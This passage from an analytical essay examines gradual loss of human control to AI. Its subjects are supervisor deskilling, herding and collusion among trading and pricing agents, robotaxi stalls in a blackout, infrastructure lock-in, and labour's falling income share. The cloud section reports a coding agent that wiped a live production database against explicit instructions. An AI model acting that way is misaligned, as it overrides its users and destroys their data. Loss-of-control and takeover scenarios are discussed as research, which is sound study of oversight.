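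The evidence for rotation is weaker. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they were already alternating between days with and without AI, while the Japanese doctors had a similar arrangement and showed no decline. An article reprinted in Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Drills also do little for a supervisor who has the skill but defers anyway. That person needs a reason to disagree, such as having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

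Preserving skill costs money, and good automation makes the expense look unnecessary. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors, while one with a poorer checker catches 86.8%. The first organisation keeps up no routine practice because its staff's skill adds little while the checker works. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 21.5% of errors and the second catches 75%. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half the errors during any failure would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%.

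Retraining supervisors only after a failure leaves a period when their skills may be too low. If they lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to take effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But as Gan and Gan note, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

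## What happens in markets where agents deal with agents

A supervisor can keep every skill they need and still see only their own company's agents. In a market, those agents respond to other companies' agents, and together they can produce a result that no supervisor wanted. Finance has the longest experience of this. Well before 2010, trading firms had handed much of their buying and selling to fast programs. Most of these were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they reacted to one another faster than a person can read a screen.

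### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

That afternoon, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and wrote a report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds a study of every account that traded in the market where the fall began.

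That market was for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile and buyers were growing scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold.

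Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. A program might be set to sell 9% of the volume each minute. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 9,000. If fast traders buy some of these and pass them back and forth, volume might rise to 150,000 even though no additional investors want to hold contracts, and the program would then sell 13,500.

Fast traders bought at first, but they make money by reselling quickly and don't want to hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all short-term middlemen never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the fund's program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

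At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still add, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

Some shares fell further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, so someone with a $40 share could have sold it for $16 or less. Many of these trades came from private investors, including some with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a set point.

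People still disagree about how much of this to blame on the fund. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. US prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of manipulating the same market by placing large orders and cancelling them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. There may have been no malfunction, since the fund's program sold as its owner had set it to, and CME Group said the exchange's safeguards worked as designed.

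### What circuit breakers control

Afterwards, US exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast, and later replaced them with price bands outside which a share can't trade. They also reduced the fall needed to halt the whole stock market.

These circuit breakers let people stop a market, which is only one part of effective control. The E-mini safeguard was designed to catch cascades of stop orders that would move the price more than six index points, or about half a percent, a threshold people had chosen in advance. It stopped trading at 2:45:28 without a human decision, and nobody could have worked out the cause during the five-second pause. The fall and recovery took 36 minutes from the start of the fund's sale, but the regulators' findings, as listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out on September 30, almost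 five months later. Wiener had warned about this kind of delay, in which people understand what a machine has done only after it has finished.

The circuit breakers therefore limited the damage without giving anyone control over prices during a crash. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of May 6, and investors who got their shares back lost little more than time. A limit set in advance, combined with a way to reverse what gets past it, can still protect people who don't understand what is happening.

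But a circuit breaker responds only to sudden price moves. It doesn't stop traders from acting alike, and it would never trip in a market where prices stayed 10% too high for years. The new rules for shares also didn't settle the argument about automated trading in other markets. It restarted after sharp price moves in US government debt on October 15, 2014, according to an article on an LSE blog.

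### Trading agents that act alike

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little evidence of firms using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) does describe firms exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. The same month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly".

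Regulators therefore have few real incidents to measure, so they are trying to anticipate the first ones. The FSB lists market correlations among its four main AI-related vulnerabilities, and in October 2025 it gave supervisors a range of indicators for tracking AI adoption, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. The Bank of England told parliament in April 2026 that its tests would focus on herding that could make selloffs worse, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market whose portfolio managers are language-model agents. That work, the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), was still under way in June. Regulators worry more about cyber risk than trading, however. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey,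 told the G20 in August that AI-driven cyber risk was the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

Herding is a concern because agents built on similar models may make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose a bank runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. The bank would average one error a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on one day is about one in 13 million. If they all come from a fault in a shared model, the average is still one a day, but all 100 agents fail together on one day in a hundred. Testing each agent separately would show a 1% error rate in both cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a fleet of agents on one model as a different problem from a single agent, because the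 fleet could breach a bank's limits even if each agent looks acceptable on its own.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike the models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain. If what remained differed at random from model to model, it would cancel out in a large crowd. For *N* agents, the variance of the average remainder is

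(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

where *σ*² is the variance for a single agent and *ρ* is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. Ross and colleagues put *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which means that even an unlimited number of agents would make the typical remainder only about 31% smaller than a single agent's.

More capable models also behaved more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more similar than models from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may add less variety than it seems to. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

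The same team then put agents into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as agents did more of the trading. When agents did all the trading, the average pricing error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. This agrees with *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), in which language-model traders kept prices near an asset's underlying value, showed little tendency to form bubbles, and varied less in strategy than people do.

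That lack of variety was harmful when the agents shared a false belief. In another set of runs, every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round, all describing the displayed value as 25% to 30% too high. When agents did all the trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

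The test was harsh because the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate and every agent read it. The random traders couldn't be fooled because they read nothing. A real market has investors who ignore the news or bet against it. These runs included only three models, so the claim that better models make markets riskier rests mainly on the comparison of trading scenarios. But the result identifies a weakness that testing agents one at a time could miss. A firm might accept that its own agent sometimes trades on a false story, since one such trader barely moves a price, without knowing that its rivals' agents would trade on the same story in the same minute.

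### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Agents can also settle into a result that suits their owners and hurts everyone else. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might each earn $1,000 a day if they compete hard and $1,500 if both charge a high price. If one then undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns $2,200 a day, an extra $700, until its rival responds.

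Now suppose the rival responds after a day by cutting its own price and keeping it low for two days before raising it again. The station that cut its price first gains $700 and then loses $500 on each of those two days, so it would have done better to leave its price alone. If both stations expect this, both keep charging the high price.

Undercutting a rival is less profitable the faster the rival responds. If the rival takes a week to notice, undercutting earns an extra $4,900, and it would take ten days of low prices to wipe out that gain. If the rival responds within an hour, the gain is about $29, and an hour and a half of low prices would wipe it out. Software that watches competitors' prices all day therefore makes high prices easier to sustain, even before it learns anything.

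A program can discover this arrangement through trial and error. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program keeps a table of how much profit it expects, now and later, from charging price *p* after seeing recent prices *s*. Each time it tries a price, it updates the entry:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* [*π* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here *π* is the profit the program has just made, *s*′ is the new set of prices, and the last term is its estimate of the best it can do from there. The number *α* sets how fast it learns, and *γ* sets how much weight it gives to later profit. If price cuts keep leading to price wars, the entries for price cuts fall and the program stops making them. This happens even though its owner has asked only for profit and the two programs have never exchanged a message.

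In simulations published in 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello found that pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. When they forced one program to undercut, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed a very large number of practice rounds in an unusually stable market, so it wasn't obvious that the same thing would happen in real markets.

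Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied whether pricing software weakens competition among German petrol stations, where the software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with competitors but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern points to weaker competition, because software that only forecast demand better should have helped lone stations too.

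Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. An owner might therefore influence prices without realising it.

The owners keep control of their own programs. Either station could order a price cut, but it would lose money. Drivers are the ones who have lost something, because they never had a say in the programs and relied on competition to protect them. Competition law gives them limited help because it mostly targets agreements between companies, and these companies made none. A regulator with access to both programs could repeat Calvano's test and see how one responds when the other cuts its price. Inspecting either program alone would show much less, since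 the punishment only appears in response to a rival.

### Agents that bargain for people

Drivers might do better with their own agents to find the cheapest petrol, but only if those agents were good enough. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people's agents are better than others'. In it, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

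Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the participants then met and exchanged the goods.

People with the weaker agent did worse. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. At the real market's rate of between five and six trades per participant, having the weaker agent would cost someone about $14 on prices alone. Anthropic warns that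 its estimates could overstate the effect, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They gave these preferences after seeing the results of all four markets, which an ordinary customer would not see.

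In this market, the instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model they had, and they hadn't chosen the model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview.

The traders were colleagues exchanging small items in a friendly office, and Anthropic did little to make the market competitive. A company selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit weak agents. A loss of $2.50 on a lamp would be serious at the same percentage on a year's rent or an insurance policy, and the customer would be just as unlikely to notice it. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 about how a model's size affects its negotiating.

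Better agents don't necessarily fix every problem. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which customers' agents placed orders with businesses' agents. Even leading models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering something better. This hurt customers, who got worse matches, and businesses whose agents took longer to prepare good offers. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment couldn't show whether real ones would mind, but a real customer who saw only the winning offer would have had nothing to compare it with.

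### Who controls the joint result

In their conceptual paper *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) argue that most agents will be proxies for the people or groups that own them, and that conflict between agents will reflect conflict between their owners' interests. The pricing programs fit this view well, since the stations gain what the drivers lose. The flash crash fits less well, because the mutual fund company wanted to protect its investors, and selling into a collapsing market was a bad way to do it. The agents in the simulation by Ross and colleagues all traded for profit, and together they pushed the price away from the asset's value. People can therefore control each agent without controlling what the agents do together.

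An economist could reply that this is true of every market, and that people can't lose control of prices to agents if they never had it. Nobody controls the price of bread, and people generally count that as an advantage, because prices respond to millions of buyers and bakers whom no official could direct. Crashes and price-fixing also happened long before computers. Human traders panic and copy one another, and the experiments suggest that agents might produce fewer bubbles.

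The reply is right about prices, but speed weakens some of the other ways people have controlled markets. A human panic lasting a day gives a regulator time to telephone the banks, or a long-term investor time to decide that shares have become cheap, but on May 6, 2010, the market ran out of buyers in 13 minutes. Fast responses from rivals also make undercutting pointless, as with the petrol stations, and undercutting normally protects customers.

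Opacity weakens other checks on these markets. Shoppers can compare posted prices, but they may have nothing to compare when agents negotiate each price privately. Firms may not know which models their competitors' agents use, so they can't tell whether a thousand traders are judging independently or relying on the same few models. Officials may have complete records of who traded and still be unable to explain why. According to GMA Network, the FSB's June report adds that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly.

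People could still control the joint result through the rules of the market. The FSB finished its 12 recommended practices in October 2026 (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). They are voluntary and address what each institution should do, so the market could still go wrong even if every institution complied. Breeden is more concerned with that possibility. She thinks having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. She has asked whether authorities could build public goals into trading agents' goals, or whether they need a kill switch that limits or stops trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

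The market was short of buyers in the May 6 crash. If AI agents came to do most of the buying as well as the selling, a kill switch for agents alone would remove many of the buyers left in a crash like that. Pausing everyone, as the five-second halt did, avoids this problem, but a market can't stay closed for long without hurting people who need to sell. An authority could use the switch with some confidence only if enough other traders were ready to take over, and it would need to keep those traders in business while agents were cheaper.

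## Power grids, vehicles and cloud systems that are hard to take back

A stock exchange can close for an afternoon while people work out what went wrong, but a power grid has to keep running because hospitals and water pumps need electricity. A grid company that stops trusting its dispatch program must therefore run the grid some other way while it investigates. It can do that only if it has kept the means to operate without the program. The fifth step in the argument is that companies gradually lose those means.

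### How a company loses the way back

Returning to manual control is easy when a company first lets an agent run part of a grid, because the old control desk and its operators are still there. Suppose a transmission line can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). Operators working by hand keep it at 800 or below to leave room for mistakes, but the agent reacts faster and can safely run it at 950. For the first few months nobody uses the extra 150 MW, so the company could switch the agent off without any customer noticing.

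Over the next few years, the operators retire and the company doesn't replace them. It scraps the manual desk when spare parts run out. A factory and a data centre sign contracts for the additional 150 MW, and a neighbouring grid company starts planning around the agent's forecasts. Although nobody has decided to give up control of the grid, switching the agent off would now cut about 16% of the line's supply, even if the company could find people to run the line.

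Once nobody in charge would accept the consequences of switching the AI off, the company is locked in. A practical test is whether the operator can switch it off, for how long, and with what loss of service. An off switch alone isn't enough, because people have to run the grid while the AI is off. If manual operation needs 12 people at a time, each working 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes about 50 people. A company that has kept only 12 can run the grid by hand for a shift, but not for the month it might need to repair a faulty model.

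A company could replace an AI planner with older software that follows fixed rules, which would be much easier than bringing back a room full of operators to do the work manually. People would still regain a good deal of effective control, because engineers can read and change fixed rules.

### The entanglement argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that this process could spread through a whole economy. Firms that refuse to rely on AI would fall behind. Once AI-run operations set the pace, people would need still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody could separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, and people would no longer have the skills to take over. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement".

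Nearly all of this is argument, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how much harm switching off any AI system would now cause. Their firmest observation is that societies can't shut off their power grids without immense harm, and they expect the same to become true of AI. But people still control the grids they depend on, because they can change a grid's owners, fuels, prices and control software while the power stays on. Dependence on AI would take away this control only if nobody could correct or replace the AI without interrupting the service.

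Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a reason not to be very reassured by years of smooth operation. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents, so small faults can combine into a large failure. Deep integration of AI weakens a system, and the weakness stays hidden until some event exposes it. Chin cites the flash crash of 2010, which followed years of gradual automation, as a precedent. This account is also conceptual and contains no data on infrastructure, but it suggests that companies should try switching the AI off before a crisis forces them to.

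### Electricity and cooling

AI still seems to have a limited role in running physical plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other security agencies on safely using AI with the equipment and software that control physical processes. It lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. Near the machinery, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or spot anomalies. Higher up, models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models are typically used on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. These are examples, not survey results, so they don't show how many companies have gone further.

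In 2018, Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling cooling at several of its data centres, choosing new settings every five minutes and saving about 30% of the energy used for cooling. Staff decided when to use it and could return the plant to ordinary control rules at any time. Switching the AI off is practical because those rules can run the plant indefinitely, though cooling then uses about 43% more energy than with the AI.

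Switching the AI off could be more disruptive if the company had used the saving to run more servers. Suppose a site has 120 MW of power and needs 2 MW of cooling for every 10 MW of servers, so it can run 100 MW of servers. If the AI cuts cooling power by 30%, the site can run about 105 MW. Switching the AI off at full load then means shutting down about 5% of the servers, which most companies would accept in an emergency. Running a system closer to its limits makes a company dependent on the AI only in proportion to the improvement the AI brought. Losing staff and manual equipment can create more dependence than that, because it can leave the company unable to run the system at all.

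In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies' old equipment still allowed manual operation, so crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The attack did not involve AI, but manual control would also help a company whose dispatch agent had failed, provided that people could still work the switches and enough of them knew how.

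### Robotaxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area. Each car steers, brakes and crosses junctions on its own. It treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a person before going. Remote staff advise the cars without driving them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that gets no answer waits, and if it still can't move, someone has to retrieve it.

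Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Such a backlog can grow quickly. If ten remote staff could each answer two requests a minute, they would keep up with 20 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog would grow by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait another 15 minutes.

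*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, gives the city's side. It uses figures Waymo disclosed to count 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of them, so as many as 64 may have needed someone to retrieve the car. One stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline 31 times. One of those calls lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

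Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Fire department records list three. The city thinks there were other problems that staff were too busy with the emergency to record. It also concedes that it can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

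The trouble continued after Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most reports of it between 6 and 8. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, pointed out that someone might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. An off switch for a fleet therefore has to include a way to get the cars off the road.

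Waymo's operations were probably more at fault than the AI's driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The substation fire and the dark traffic lights were also ordinary failures. Waymo's fallback depended on people, and the company had too few of them when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

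Waymo responded to the shortage of human reviewers by having its cars ask for help less often. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, after which cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The change was probably sensible, since one instruction to every car gives people more useful control in a blackout than hundreds of separate answers. It also means that a mistake in how the cars handle dark junctions could affect the whole fleet before anyone notices.

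San Francisco could do without Waymo for as long as necessary because it still had buses, ordinary taxis and private cars. If robotaxis carried half the city's journeys and the bus company had cut its routes to match, suspending the robotaxis would itself be an emergency. The city has asked regulators to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans with exercises, on the road where necessary. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman went further, arguing that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

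Waymo currently pays less than it should to have its disabled cars removed. According to SFCTA, San Francisco County's transport authority, city officials and the company agree that they rely too much on first responders for this work. Waymo has less reason to pay for its own crews when it can count on firefighters to move its cars.

A warehouse's layout can lock a company in to using robots, though not necessarily to the AI that directs them. In some warehouses, robots carry shelves to human pickers. Software decides which robot fetches which shelf and by what route, while people pick the goods, clear jams and choose which orders matter most. If a new AI planner causes problems, the company can return to an older routing program and accept slower work. But if it has packed the shelves together without aisles, it can't easily send people in to do the robots' job.

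### Agents that change live computer systems

In cloud computing, companies rent computers and software over the internet, so undoing an agent's changes doesn't require rebuilding anything physical. An agent can install an update, add servers or delete a database within seconds. People decide which systems it can reach and which changes need approval. If a change goes wrong, they usually restore an earlier version from a backup, which can be quick if the backup is complete and the agent couldn't alter it.

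*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding agent that wiped an entire live production database after explicit instructions not to change anything. The agent still had the access it needed to do so. The playbook recommends giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. An agent with read-only access to the database could not have wiped it, even if it had ignored the same instructions.

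This was fairly clearly an AI failure, since the agent chose an action that nobody had programmed or requested. Ordinary automation can do more damage. In October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and left a key database service without a working internet address. The automation couldn't repair the fault, so engineers had to do it by hand, and services took more than 14 hours to return to normal. Amazon traced the failure to a timing problem in conventional software. An outage in a system that uses AI is therefore weak evidence about AI unless someone can trace the fault to a choice the AI made.

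The Amazon outage is better evidence about dependence. Many businesses could do little but wait, because moving to another provider would have taken far longer than the repair. They had accepted this risk before AI agents were changing live systems. Agents could make it worse if they altered systems so often that engineers no longer knew which earlier version was safe to restore, but neither case shows that happening.

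### What security agencies ask of operators

Guidance from CISA and its partners covers much of the switch-off test. It calls for any process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they stop using it. They should also list the components that rely on AI, since a company can't judge the effects of switching something off without knowing what depends on it.

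The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a plant could end up depending on AI its owner never chose separately. The agencies suggest contracts that let the operator disable such features, and advise operators to ask whether a product can work without constant access to its vendor's cloud.

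The guidance is voluntary. The agencies also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed, and they recommend training and clear procedures. But they don't tell operators to practise running the plant without AI for a set number of hours each year, so a company could follow the guidance with a written procedure that nobody had tried under load.

Some existing drills come close to testing whether people could run a power grid without an AI agent. North American reliability rules require grid operators to test their backup for a lost control centre every year, for at least two continuous hours. This shows that operators can switch to another set of controls. But if the backup centre used the same dispatch agent, the test would not show whether people could manage without it. A better drill would switch the agent off and record how much load the staff could serve,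 and for how long. It would have to start in a simulator or on a mild day, because a first attempt during peak summer demand would be too risky.

### Slow machinery and simple safeguards

Many engineers would object that people are unlikely to lose control of physical infrastructure without noticing. Power stations and transformers last for decades, and owners replace them a few at a time. Regulators and insurers want evidence before they accept a new control system. The nine agencies note that AI may be too slow for some control tasks and may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. People would therefore have years to notice growing dependence, unlike with a software product that changes every week.

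Grids also have simple protective devices. A relay on a power line measures the current and, if it exceeds a set level, trips a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. The relay works independently of the dispatch program, so an agent can't keep an overloaded line in service without access to the relay's settings, however clever its plan is. Many modern relays are digital and engineers can adjust them remotely, so a company has to deliberately keep that access from its agents.

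These devices are good protection against a dangerous command, but they protect equipment better than they protect the electricity supply. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realise that lines were failing. Relays, working as designed, disconnected overloaded lines, but the power shifted to other lines and overloaded them too, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity. Relays also don't prevent lock-in, because they can't run the grid for a week while staff repair a faulty agent.

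Slow change also delays recovery, so a company that took ten years to lose its manual operators and equipment can't get them back in a month. The objection is strongest for sudden failures and for the next few years. It's weaker when an owner adds AI carefully and meets every safety standard, but never checks whether the plant could still run without it.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale for judging how serious such failures are. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control of AI, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. They then divided outcomes into three degrees:

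- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a threshold that US officials used in 2011 to identify national-level events. They class the wiped database as a deviation. The 1,593 San Francisco stoppages were also far below the line, since they would have had to cost an average of nearly $880,000 each to reach it.

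One hypothetical scenario that Stix and colleagues priced comes from earlier work by Kalra and Boudreaux. In it, American utilities hand much of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. People buy batteries, which raises demand further, and the AI responds by taking control of power stations and slowing battery production. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. That assumption gives an idea of the scale of such a disaster but isn't evidence that one is likely.

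In another hypothetical scenario, humanity has to shut down a "production web" of automated companies, like the one in Critch's story, and even the best outcome is decades of economic hardship. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of this lock-in by comparing the shutdown to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% in three years. The same fall today would cost about $16.7 trillion. They consider this figure conservative, but it depends entirely on the comparison, because nobody knows how much of the economy would stop.

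Stix and colleagues deliberately left gradual disempowerment out of their study, and their scale would be seriously flawed as a measure of it because it uses economic damage to measure both how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop. Suppose an agent ran a grid cheaply and reliably for 20 years, and by the end nobody could take the grid back. It would have caused no damage, so it wouldn't count even as a deviation on the scale. The damage would appear only when someone tried to switch the agent off, and an owner who was happy with the service might never try.

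## Whether people keep command of wealth when agents do the work

Even if nobody can take a power grid back from the agent that runs it, the grid's owner still collects the profits and can spend them freely. The sixth step in the argument is that people lose control of wealth too, as agents come to direct a growing share of income and investment. Most people influence the economy by working and by spending what they earn, while a smaller number also influence it through what they own. Agents that do the work threaten wages first, so whether people keep their influence depends largely on whether ownership can replace wages as its source.

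### People as workers and buyers

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mostly people producing things for other people. They put labour's share of US output at about 60%, which they call remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP). The two figures overlap because a barista's wages count in the first, and count again in the second when the barista buys shoes. If agents did the work, strikes would lose their power, and people without wages would have less to spend.

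One official measure of the labour share fell to a record low of 52.8%, well below 60%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, and the series goes back to 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. This measure divides pay by output in the business sector outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year may become the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls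 to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI agents can't explain most of this fall. The bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series (2026) puts the second-quarter share 1.8% below its level a year earlier, which works out at about 53.8% in mid-2025. So about ten of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were lost before then, when few firms had agents doing much of their work. The share fell faster over the latest year than the average of 0.4 points a year, but one year is too short to tell whether AI contributed.

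Kulveit and colleagues describe consumer spending as fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, even though the labour share had been falling for years by then. Households can also spend dividends, pensions, benefits and borrowed money, so people can keep some of their influence as buyers after losing wages. But the people who receive the dividends are often not the ones who lost the wages.

### What models predict for wages

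Machines have usually made workers more valuable, because a person with a lorry can move more goods than a person with a cart. Growiec and Prettner expect this to end once machines can do every essential task. People would then find work only while they cost less than the machines.

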